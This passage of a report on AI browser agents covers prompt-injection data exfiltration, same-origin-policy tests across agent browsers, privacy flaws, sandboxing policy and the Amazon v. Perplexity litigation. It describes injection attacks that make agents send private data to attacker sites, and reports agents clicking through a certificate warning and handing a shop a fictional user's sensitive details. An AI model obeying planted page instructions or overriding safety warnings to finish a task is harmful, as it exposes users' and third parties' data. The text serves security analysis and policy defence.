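In the user's everyday browser, the agent opens the webmail site in a new tab. The user's cookies sign it in, and it reads the booking. It then opens a page at collector.example with the details written into the page's address, so the request itself delivers them. The process sandbox doesn't intervene because no page tried to reach the user's files, and the same-origin policy doesn't because no script read the email. In a similar demonstration described by Willison, Brave's security team used a Reddit post to make Comet read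 the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery and take the resulting code from a signed-in Gmail account. Chrome's design could stop the suitcase attack at two points. The software that approves origins should refuse the webmail site because it has nothing to do with suitcases, and Chrome limits addresses written by the model to known public ones.

In a clean profile, the webmail site shows the agent a sign-in page, so the booking stays private. But the user has given the agent a home address for the delivery, and perhaps a card number. The network is open, so the agent can still send these details to collector.example.

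If the agent runs in a virtual machine that can connect only to the shop and its payment service, the request to collector.example fails. But an attacker who expected this could have told the agent to publish the home address in a product review, or to change the delivery address on the order. The virtual machine would allow either action, because the shop is on its list of permitted addresses. Trail of Bits also got data out of agentic browsers through addresses that such lists would normally permit, so a short list is safer than a long one.

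Confirmation is the only safeguard left at that point. A user who asked for a suitcase would probably be surprised by a request to publish a review, but a wrong delivery address in an order summary is much easier to miss.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined how far real products preserve the same-origin policy. In late January and early February 2026 they tested seven browsers and extensions on a Mac, using two web domains of their own. They wrote on one page that a fictional Alice liked cats, and in a frame embedded in it from the other domain that she liked horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If it mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They recorded a "no" only after at least three further attempts, each in a new chat.

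| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page on request | Reads a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After asking to switch modes | No |
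| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Many ads load in frames, so an agent that can both read a frame and type may carry data between the page and the ad's owner, in either direction. The first four entries in the table met both conditions.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed such an attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Text on the page instructed the agent to include the frame's contents in its summary and enter the summary into a form, which then submitted automatically. The attack let an outer page steal from a frame, and also let a frame steal from the outer page. The first is less realistic because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them, so the greater worry is a malicious ad that steals from the page around it.

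The other three products refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instructions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers did not try to write better ones, and a more persuasive prompt could overcome a model's refusal. They also can't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to do it. Firefox's design clearly rules the attack out, since the agent receives only the text of the outer page.

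Claude for Chrome can also insert its own JavaScript into any page or frame. In their FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against it in particular. They tested it with a setting that lets it act without asking, so a user who keeps the usual confirmations has more protection than the test suggests.

Chat memory also carried information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, collected from pages on both domains. In the same way, an agent could remember a false telephone number for the user's bank from a phishing page and later give it as an answer, even if the page contained no injected instruction. A clean profile might not prevent this, because most of the products save chats to the user's account with the provider.

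Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington, where the two researchers work. The university says there is no clear way yet to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' capabilities. OpenAI has since retired Atlas. Brave's result is also out of date, because its AI browsing feature, which can act on pages, reached ordinary releases only after the tests.

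In June, a second team, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tried more elaborate instructions in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They had agents handle private data on one page, such as an inbox or a bank account, and then do a harmless task on another site, where an attacker had planted an instruction. In total, the private data reached the second site in 99 of Atlas's 150 runs and in 92 of Comet's 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comet's refusals in the earlier tests are therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined attacker. The pages were imitations of real sites, and the researchers tailored each instruction to its page.

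Wang, Chen and colleagues also report leaks without any attacker. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise a whole page and write the summary into a text box on that page. In every run the summary included data from an embedded frame. The request covered everything on the page, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. BrowserOS did not mix data from the two sites when it visited them one after the other with no planted instruction.

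Their proposed repair, SOPGuard, labels data with the origin it came from and keeps the label when the model rewords the data. If the agent is about to write the data to a different origin, SOPGuard pauses it and asks the user to approve the transfer. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero and made tasks about 2% to 6% slower. But the researchers don't count approved transfers as violations, even if the user approves them without reading the request. Entering the user's address at a new shop could trigger the same request as an attack.

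### Eight agents and 30 privacy problems

Isolation can also remove protections that the user's normal browser provides. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents in 15 ways and counted a problem only where the agent did worse than the browser it was built on. In some tests, they asked each agent to find the lowest price on a small shoe shop's website, where one of the linked pages would, for example, show a cookie banner or demand an email address first.

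They found 30 problems, at least two in every agent. Seven of these reflect an ordinary design choice, running the agent's model on someone else's servers, but others are serious faults that could expose a user's bank password. Six agents opened a known phishing test page without a warning, although Chrome would have shown one. Director, a cloud agent from Browserbase, accepted expired and revoked security certificates, and its browser was 16 major versions out of date. Browser Use's browser did warn of an untrusted certificate, but the Claude model that controlled it clicked through the warning to finish the task.

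The four agents that ran in a container or in the cloud (ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Director and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use) did no better than the four that ran directly on the user's machine. They account for 17 of the problems, and the other four account for 13. These simple counts don't show which group is safer, but they show that isolation and privacy are separate properties.

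Claude Computer Use is the clearest case of an agent disclosing personal data from inside a sandbox. It ran in a container, where it could not touch the user's own files or browser. Earlier in the conversation, the researchers had told it about a fictional user called Sarah. When a shop's page offered a discount in exchange for personal details, it supplied her email address, postcode, login, age, gender, sexual orientation and race. It would also have entered her credit card number, but a safety alert stopped it. The container did not prevent the disclosure because the details were already in the conversation and submitting a web form is ordinary traffic.

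Some providers have since fixed problems. Perplexity had added the missing phishing warnings to Comet by 2 December 2025. Browserbase dismissed the reports about Director, but the agent was using a current browser by November. OpenAI dismissed the report about missing warnings in ChatGPT Agent. Google gave the same problem in Project Mariner its second-highest priority, and Amazon paid a reward for the report about its agent, Nova Act, but both companies were still investigating when Ukani and colleagues published. Anthropic had asked for more information, and Browser Use had not replied.

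### What still reaches the website

An agent can't buy anything without sending the shop an order, so a sandbox has to let orders through if the agent is to be useful. The same access lets the agent submit a hundred mistaken orders, a false review or a flood of contact forms. A sandbox even helps a user who means to cause trouble, because it protects their machine from the sites they abuse.

Sandboxing often benefits websites other than the one the agent is visiting. If the suitcase agent runs in a clean profile, a hidden instruction on the shop's page is less of a threat to the user's bank, because the agent is not logged in there. A list of permitted addresses keeps the agent away from every site that is not on it. The shop itself benefits mainly from having the user confirm each purchase, which should reduce mistaken orders and returns.

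So the shop has little reason to admit an agent just because it is sandboxed. A shop worried about false reviews or bulk buying would do better to limit what each account can do.

### Can a site tell that an agent is sandboxed?

An ordinary web request doesn't prove where the browser runs or what else it can reach, even with a Web Bot Auth signature. A provider could add a signed statement that its agent runs in a virtual machine, but the site would have to trust the provider. Special hardware can verify which software a machine has loaded, which would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't show the site which accounts the user had signed in to or which details the agent had in its conversation.

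A site can look for indirect signs of a sandbox. For example, it can reasonably guess from ChatGPT Agent's standard screen size and processor count that the agent runs on a virtual machine and can't access the files on the user's laptop. But it can't tell whether the machine's network access is restricted, or whether the user has signed in to a bank in another tab.

Browser storage is easier to examine. Ukani and colleagues' test page saved the time of a visit in several kinds of browser storage and checked for it on the next visit. Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director all kept it in at least one kind of storage, so a cloud browser may still hold data from earlier visits. Director neither told its users about the stored data nor let them delete it. A visitor with no stored data may be an isolated agent, a person in a private window or a new customer.

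The absence of such signs doesn't rule out a sandbox either. A virtual machine can run on the user's own laptop and connect through the home network, and a separate profile in the user's browser looks to a site like the user's usual profile without its cookies.

### Isolation makes an agent easier to recognise

The measures that protect the user tend to remove what makes the agent look like the user to a website. A clean profile has none of the user's cookies. A virtual machine can replace the user's laptop with standard hardware, and moving it to the cloud often replaces the home connection too. Providers have good reasons to keep these machines identical, since that makes them easier to update and to wipe after use, but it also makes them recognisable.

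Sites can also see small differences in setup. ChatGPT Agent kept cookies between sessions but not two other common kinds of storage, a combination that few people's browsers would show. Director's user-agent string revealed to every site it visited that its browser was outdated and had known security holes.

Being recognisable matters little to an agent that signs its requests, because it has already disclosed its provider. It matters more to an agent that is trying to pass as a person, and attempts to hide the signs of isolation can weaken the user's protection. Browser Use, for example, automatically let sites send notifications, and Ukani and colleagues found from its source code that it did this to avoid fingerprinting. Sites that block every agent they recognise also push users towards weaker protection, because the agent most likely to get past such a block is the one in the user's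 everyday browser, where the user is still signed in to email and bank accounts.

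## Should sandboxing be required or recommended?

Whether a browser agent runs in a sandbox currently depends on the product. Some agents always run in isolation. Others are developer tools whose makers advise developers to supply a sandbox. A third group runs in the same browser the user uses for email and banking.

| Arrangement | Examples | Who chooses the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation built in | ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, Google Cloud's browser for agents, Browser Use's hosted agents | The provider |
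| Isolation advised | The computer-use tools that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer developers, Browser Use's open-source library | The developer |
| The user's ordinary browser | Claude for Chrome, the ChatGPT extension, Chrome's auto browse when it runs locally, Comet | The user, by choosing the product |

OpenAI and Google have products in all three rows, so a customer can learn about a product from its arrangement, but not about the company's general approach to safety.

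ChatGPT Agent works on what OpenAI calls a "virtual computer", and its command-line terminal has only limited network access, according to the AI Agent Index. Google Cloud's *Computer Use* describes a service for businesses that creates a container with a browser inside for the customer's agent to control. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes Browser Use's move to micro-VMs, small virtual machines designed to start quickly. The AI Agent Index says that for Browser Use a sandbox "appears to be recommended but not required", which fits the company's free library better than its hosted service.

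The AI Agent Index found no documented sandbox for Comet. It also lists reports of a hidden interface through which Comet could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. Claude for Chrome relies on confirmations instead of isolation.

A single product can run some tasks inside a sandbox and others outside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, normally handles files and commands inside a virtual machine. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, quoting Anthropic, reports that the agent operates the screen and the Chrome browser outside that machine, directly on the user's computer. A user who has heard that Cowork runs in a virtual machine could easily assume that the browser does too.

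Across the 30 products in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine, mostly developer tools and browser agents. As with disclosure, a lack of documentation doesn't prove that a product has no sandbox. Seven of the 13 products for automating business work let customers set up guardrails but have no documented containment.

### What providers tell developers

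A developer who builds an agent with a computer-use tool has to supply the browser or desktop, and the model receives only screenshots of it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and the equivalent guides from OpenAI and Google all recommend isolation, some more strongly than others.

| Provider | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "consider taking precautions such as" a dedicated virtual machine or container | Advice |
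| Anthropic, later in the same guide | "Computer use requires a sandboxed computing environment" | Worded as a requirement |
| OpenAI | "Use an isolated browser or VM" | Instruction |
| OpenAI, on browsers that run locally | "Recommended safeguards" | Advice |
| Google | "Run your agent in a sandboxed VM or container" | Instruction, in a list of things developers "will need to set up" |

Anthropic's "requires" is less strict than it sounds. The sentence introduces a list of components, such as a virtual display, that the developer has to assemble. Anthropic also can't tell whether the developer has isolated them, because a screenshot of a sandboxed desktop can look the same as one of an ordinary laptop. Anthropic explains that it adds standard text to each computer-use request to tell the model that it has "access to a sandboxed computing environment". The model therefore receives this assurance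 even if the developer has skipped the sandbox.

The advice has changed little as the products have matured. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already included the phrase "consider taking precautions such as". In its guide, Google has changed "you should run" the agent in a controlled environment to the instruction "Run". But Google still accepts a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions as a sandbox in its list of best practices, although a profile protects the developer's files much less than a virtual machine does.

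Developers often start from sample code, so the samples may matter as much as the guides' recommendations. Google's sample opens a browser on the developer's machine, with a comment advising a sandbox "in production". The browser starts without the developer's logins, but it doesn't run in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's first sample also uses a local browser, but it blocks all the page's network requests and lets the model only take screenshots and click one control. A developer who copies it has to remove restrictions before the agent can do anything else.

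### The case for a requirement

The first argument for requiring sandboxing is that people skip optional steps. An agent usually performs just as well in a demonstration without a sandbox, so a developer in a hurry sees no immediate benefit from the work of building one. A user who installs an extension may never see the developers' advice to use one.

Critics can reply that not every agent needs the same protection. A developer testing an agent on a blank page risks very little, and requiring a virtual machine for every experiment would mostly create paperwork. This is a reason to limit a requirement to agents that reach real websites and accounts, but it doesn't address the case of people who install an agent in their everyday browser without understanding the risk.

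Harm to outsiders is a stronger reason to require sandboxing. Suppose the agent shopping for a suitcase is working in a browser where the user is signed in to email. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, it could read messages that friends and colleagues sent in confidence, or write to them in the user's name. These people did not choose the agent, but they bear part of the risk when the provider saves money by not sandboxing it. A clear warning might be enough if only the user could be hurt.

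A sandbox addresses only part of this harm, because it can't stop a false review on the shop's own website. The argument therefore supports separating the agent from accounts it doesn't need.

The third argument is about defaults, which can differ between providers even for similar protections against prompt injection. Anthropic automatically scans what the tool returns for injected instructions, and a developer has to contact its support team to turn the scanning off. Google offers a comparable scan of screenshots, but it is off unless the developer adds a setting.

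The same reasoning applies to sandboxes, but it supports sandboxing by default more than requiring it. If most people keep the default settings, a provider could protect most of them by isolating the agent from the start and letting the rest opt out.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that many tasks need the user's logins. An agent can't change a railway booking, for example, without access to the customer's account.

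An isolated browser can still hold one login. The user can sign in to the railway there without signing in to email or a bank, so a hidden instruction on the railway's pages would expose less. The user does have to sign in an extra time, perhaps with a code from a phone. The method of signing in also affects the risk. Anthropic tells developers whose agent must log in to put the username and password in the prompt, but warns that logins increase the harm prompt injection can do. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser keeps the password from the model.

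This reply works less well for tasks that combine accounts. An agent that has to find a booking in the user's email, check the calendar and then change the train needs all three logins at once. Using all three in one virtual machine protects the files on the user's laptop, but a misled agent could still send information from the email account to another site.

Sandboxes also take money and time. A remote browser needs a server for every task, and a virtual machine on a laptop takes up memory. A large provider can apparently afford the expense, since Cundric writes that Browser Use runs "millions of web agents". A hobbyist who runs the company's free library has no such infrastructure, but could use a separate browser profile at almost no cost.

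OpenAI warns developers that a company hosting the browser on its own servers may charge separately and has its own data policy. A law that in practice forced everyone to use hosted browsers would send more people's browsing through a few companies and make agents easier for sites to recognise and block. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by accepting isolation on the user's own computer.

A sandboxing requirement would be hard to enforce for open-source software. Staufer and colleagues count seven products in the Index whose agent framework is open source, including Browser Use. If such a program refused to start outside a container, anyone with a little skill could delete the check, and people who want to use an agent for fraud would be the first to do so.

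A sandboxing rule can still be useful without perfect compliance, because most people run the version they download unmodified, and a safe default would protect them. A law could also place the duty on companies that sell or operate agents, whether or not the code is open. A business that took a free library, removed the sandbox and offered the result to customers would then be responsible for removing it.

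The remaining objection is that a weak sandbox may be worse than an honest warning, because people who feel protected take more risks. Steel, which sells hosted browser sessions, tells customers that isolating a session does not determine whether an agent should follow an instruction on a page. This statement carries some weight because it goes against Steel's commercial interest. In Ukani and colleagues' test of Claude Computer Use, for example, the agent ran inside a container and still gave a shop a fictional user's personal details.

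Browserbase's *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* argues the other side, calling containment "the mitigation that scales". Browserbase sells isolated browsers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning does not depend on a sandbox being perfect. If no model can resist every injected instruction, somebody has to limit what happens after an injection succeeds. Steel's warning is compatible with this, since the two companies differ mainly in emphasis and both recommend more than a separate machine. A requirement would give false assurance mainly if it demanded "a sandbox" without stating what the agent must not be able to reach.

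### How a sandbox can fail through its settings

Requiring a sandbox would not ensure that developers configured it properly. OpenAI's instructions for setting up a practice desktop involve many choices. The desktop runs in a container that can't reach outside websites, and OpenAI tells developers not to give it their personal files or credentials. Developers can watch and control the desktop through a separate viewer. The viewer has no password, so OpenAI restricts it to connections from the same computer and warns that other people with accounts on that computer can still use it.

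These settings are reasonable for a practice exercise on a trusted machine. But if a developer turned the exercise into a public service and opened the viewer to the internet so that customers could watch their agents, a stranger could take control of the desktop. The service would still run in a container, so the developer could truthfully report that it was sandboxed. OpenAI asks for more in a deployed service, including authentication for each session, restrictions on outgoing traffic and "audited cleanup" afterwards.

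Network access is the setting most likely to change as a project grows. An agent has to reach websites to be useful, so a developer who starts with network access turned off will eventually turn it on. OpenAI recommends allowing only the sites that the task needs. Allowing every site is quicker, and the agent will appear to work just as well. The developer's company may notice the difference only when somebody checks where the traffic went, and the operators of the sites the agent visits can't detect it any more easily.

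User confirmation can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's models may return several actions in one reply, such as filling in a field and pressing a button, and these could make up a whole purchase. Anthropic therefore tells developers to ask the user before each action runs. A developer who asked only once per reply could show the user a harmless first step and then carry out the payment too.

The people who set up the environment make errors like these, so the errors are weak evidence about products whose provider manages the sandbox. They are even weaker evidence about an agent in the user's everyday browser, where there is no such sandbox to misconfigure. For that agent, the relevant question is how much it can do with the accounts already open.

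### Rules between advice and a ban

Lawmakers and companies could adopt any of four rules that are stricter than a recommendation but less strict than a ban on every agent without a sandbox. Each would deal with part of the problem.

| Rule | Who could impose it | How to verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation on by default, with an opt-out | Providers, extension stores, lawmakers | Install the product and inspect its initial settings | People who need their logins may opt out once and never return |
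| Isolation required above a risk level | Lawmakers, employers, model providers through their contracts | Check which accounts and actions an agent can reach without isolation | A hidden instruction can make a low-risk task dangerous |
| Isolation required for unattended use | Lawmakers, employers, model providers through their contracts | Leave a confirmation unanswered and see whether the agent stops | A person can be present without paying attention |
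| Independently checked isolation | Lawmakers, large customers, insurers | Have testers try to reach forbidden files, accounts and addresses | Results go out of date when the software changes |

Sandboxing by default, with an opt-out, is the easiest rule to introduce and check. For a browser extension, it could mean that the agent starts in a clean profile and the user adds accounts one at a time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires software products to come in a secure default configuration. As adopted, most of its duties apply from December 2027. The act does not specify a sandbox for browser agents, and it excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially. A regulator would have to decide whether an agent with access to every open account counts as secure by default.

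A rule based on risk needs a list of risky activities. Google has one for its computer-use tool, which can require confirmation before the agent makes payments, sends messages, creates accounts, changes sensitive records or accepts legal terms. Developers can switch off some of these protections, though Google warns that the model may still trigger confirmation prompts. A regulator could use a similar list to decide when to require isolation.

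Any sandboxing requirement should depend on what the agent can access while it works rather than only on what the user asked it to do, because a hidden instruction can turn a suitcase purchase into a search of the user's email. An agent that could access the user's bank account would need isolation even if its task was to compare suitcases. The provider could avoid the requirement by removing that access.

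The case for requiring sandboxing is particularly strong for unattended agents, because nobody is there to reject a bad action. Some of these agents may also run without other protections. For example, when Anthropic's scan detects a possible injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not suit every agent that works without a person, and lets developers turn the scan off on request.

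Some agents already work while their users are away. Pluto Security describes a Cowork feature called Dispatch, which lets a user send a task from a phone to the agent on their home computer and receive the result later. If the task involves the screen, the agent works on the real machine. Staufer and colleagues also found six business products that can start a task in response to an event, such as a new email, and finish it without anyone taking part.

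Deciding what counts as attended is difficult because a user may leave an agent running in a visible window and walk away. ChatGPT Agent has a "watch mode" that requires the user to oversee certain sensitive tasks, and Staufer and colleagues found some form of live oversight in five of the 30 products. A workable test would be whether the agent stops at a consequential step until someone responds. If it doesn't, the provider should treat the agent as unattended, even when the user is sitting in front of it.

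Independent checks would address the false assurance that the other rules might create, but Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 products. Existing certificates don't fill this gap. Perplexity, for example, lists SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect customers' data, yet the AI Agent Index found no documented containment for its Comet browser. To test a sandbox, an auditor would have to place harmless instructions on a page, see whether the agent could reach a forbidden account or address, and repeat the test after major updates.

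Of the four, a compulsory sandbox for unattended agents and a protective default for everyone else seem easiest to justify. People are least able to correct mistakes when an agent runs unattended. In other cases, a default still lets users have an agent work across their own accounts if they understand what that involves. Requiring a virtual machine for every browser agent would be harder to defend, because it would forbid many useful tasks without protecting the sites the agent is allowed to act on.

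A government could start with a less demanding rule that requires developers to publish what their sandboxes cover. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". They are writing about transparency, not compulsory isolation, but they list sandboxing documentation among the gaps developers should fill. A short statement could list the files, accounts and network addresses an agent can reach, and any feature that runs outside the sandbox. A Cowork user would then know, before sending a task from a phone, that the agent will control the real computer.

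## Can a site lawfully demand that agents identify themselves?

A website in the United States can require agents to identify themselves and turn away those that don't. It is much less clear whether the site can successfully sue the provider of an agent that doesn't identify itself. The main test so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which Amazon tried to use anti-hacking law to keep the Comet browser out of its shop. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the western states, found that Amazon was unlikely to win on that basis. No federal appeals court had applied the law to AI agents before, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

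### From a warning to an appeal

Before the Comet browser came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Smith puts Perplexity's refusal to send a user-agent string identifying its agent at the core of the dispute, because such a string would have let Amazon block the agent.

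According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also says in its complaint that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic". Amazon introduced its technical block on 19 August 2025. After an update to Comet got round it, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice more in September.

Payments Dive reported that Amazon sent Perplexity a letter on 31 October demanding that it stop, then sued on 4 November for damages and an order to keep Comet out. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute, both criminal laws against hacking that also let victims sue. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

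Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court decides the case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win, that without the order it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an order. Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that it was a close call, but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026.

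The order never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August three appeal judges lifted the order.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had used the wrong standard of review and that their decision should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

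### Who enters the customer's account?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove five things about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond what it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The result was a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

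Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed. In her view, Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. She counted the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet towards the $5,000 loss threshold. On that approach, hiding an agent can add to the loss its provider may have to pay for, because the site's staff spend time detecting it.

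The appeal depended only on the first point. When a customer asks Comet's assistant to find a product, the browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had already described "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. Smith concluded that the customer entered Amazon's system with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter it. The assistant could not have violated the CFAA either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which covers people and companies but not software.

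Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were really Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them, and cited Perplexity's own statement that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of accessing the shop's computers. Neither comparison fits well, because Safari doesn't choose the product, and a human shopper hired by Perplexity would have used a Perplexity computer rather than the customer's.

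Two earlier cases came closer, and the courts read them differently. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company that gathered people's social contacts in one place sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney relied on this decision. Smith replied that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook.

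Perplexity preferred a comparison with *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The judge found that this copying did not involve accessing Facebook's computers. Smith thought this comparison was imperfect too, because Comet's assistant actively moves around the site.

Because no precedent settled the matter, Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil suits under such a statute, because the same words define the crime. He worried in particular that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked Comet to buy batteries might be an accomplice to a federal crime, and he doubted that Congress intended this.

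Kieran McCarthy (2026), a guest author on a technology law blog, recalls in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* having called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. That seems harsh, since Chesney was following the nearest binding decision, but her short order did not explain why Perplexity, rather than the customer, was the one gaining access.

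The California claim failed for the same reason, though Smith gave less reasoning for it. California's statute also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Amazon had a better argument under this wording than under the federal statute's, because Perplexity's servers send the instructions that lead to each click. Smith answered in a single paragraph that the customer was still the person responsible for the access.

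### Whose permission counts, and does a ban change it?

The appeal judges did not decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that the site has banned, because they found that Perplexity itself had not gained access. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a provider that does gain access itself, and its users' consent will not protect it once the site has clearly told it to stop.

The consequences differ between local and cloud agents. Suppose an American railway writes to two providers to ban their agents, and both ignore the letter.

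- **Local agent.** The customer's own browser contacts the railway and signs in to the customer's account. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer gained access and the provider didn't, so a letter to the provider changes nothing under the CFAA.
- **Cloud agent.** A machine that the provider manages contacts the railway. The railway can argue that the provider has now entered its system, and that the letter cancelled any permission the customer gave.

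The cloud provider could answer that the customer is still the one using the browser, just as a customer who rents a remote computer is the one using it. The opinion stresses that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, which supports the railway's position, but it also treats the assistant as the customer's tool, which supports the provider's. Smith left open whether a provider might control an agent closely enough to gain access through it.

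If liability depends on the path a request takes, the law will favour the agents that are hardest to recognise. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, yet it could face a claim that would not apply to Comet, which reportedly passes as Chrome on the customer's own machine.

Evading a block is a separate matter from ignoring a letter. It can show that a company knew it was unwelcome, which would count against it on authorisation, but not who entered the system. Amazon and Perplexity still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon's first successful block. Smith mentions the dispute only in a footnote and does not resolve it.

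A site could also act against the customers. Amazon suspended the accounts of some people who used Comet and then reversed that decision, according to *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP suggests that customers may be the more appropriate legal target, since people generally answer for what their agents do. It also cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which the court held that a company may be liable for directing someone else to break the CFAA. That liability requires someone to have broken the CFAA, so if customers commit no offence by letting an assistant into their own accounts, Perplexity can't be liable for directing one.

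The decision has no force outside the United States, so it would not help a French railway. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally accesses a computer system without right by getting past a security measure, at least when the case is not minor. Evading a block could therefore matter more in Europe, if courts accept that a bot filter is a security measure.

### What remained undecided in December 2026

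The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction without ending the lawsuit. It judged only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. Smith repeatedly limited the decision to that evidence and wrote that the judges were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that Comet might choose a worse price or delivery option and so damage customers' opinion of the store. Smith called this harm abstract and found it just as unclear how much customers would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon's. Better evidence could change this part of the analysis but would not help Amazon on the question of access.

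Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important if it concerns which computers contact Amazon, because the August decision depended on that fact.

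Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees did might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This claim avoids Amazon's main difficulty because an employee who signs in to Amazon to test or adjust the software is not a customer using a tool.

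On 1 December the judge dismissed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). If the assistant on those devices browses from Perplexity's servers instead of the customer's device, the August reasoning might not cover it. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the claims would be valid if Amazon proved the facts it alleges.

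### A duty in the terms of service

The Ninth Circuit left sites another way to regulate access, through their terms of service for users. Smith wrote in a footnote that the decision did not impair Amazon's ability to do this.

Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself in every request. They also confine agents to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identified itself would therefore still break the terms if it signed in to a customer's account to check out. Amazon added a similar identification requirement for sellers' agents to its seller agreement in March 2026.

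A term requiring agents to identify themselves binds only those who agreed to it, while a criminal statute applies to everyone. American courts have tried to keep breaches of contract separate from crimes. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the full Ninth Circuit warned against reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in ways that would criminalize everyday computer use. Under such readings, any company could create a federal offence by adding a sentence to its website.

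The table compares a site's possible claims in general terms. The third claim falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Smith also left that claim open.

| | Unauthorised access | Breach of contract | Inducing a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
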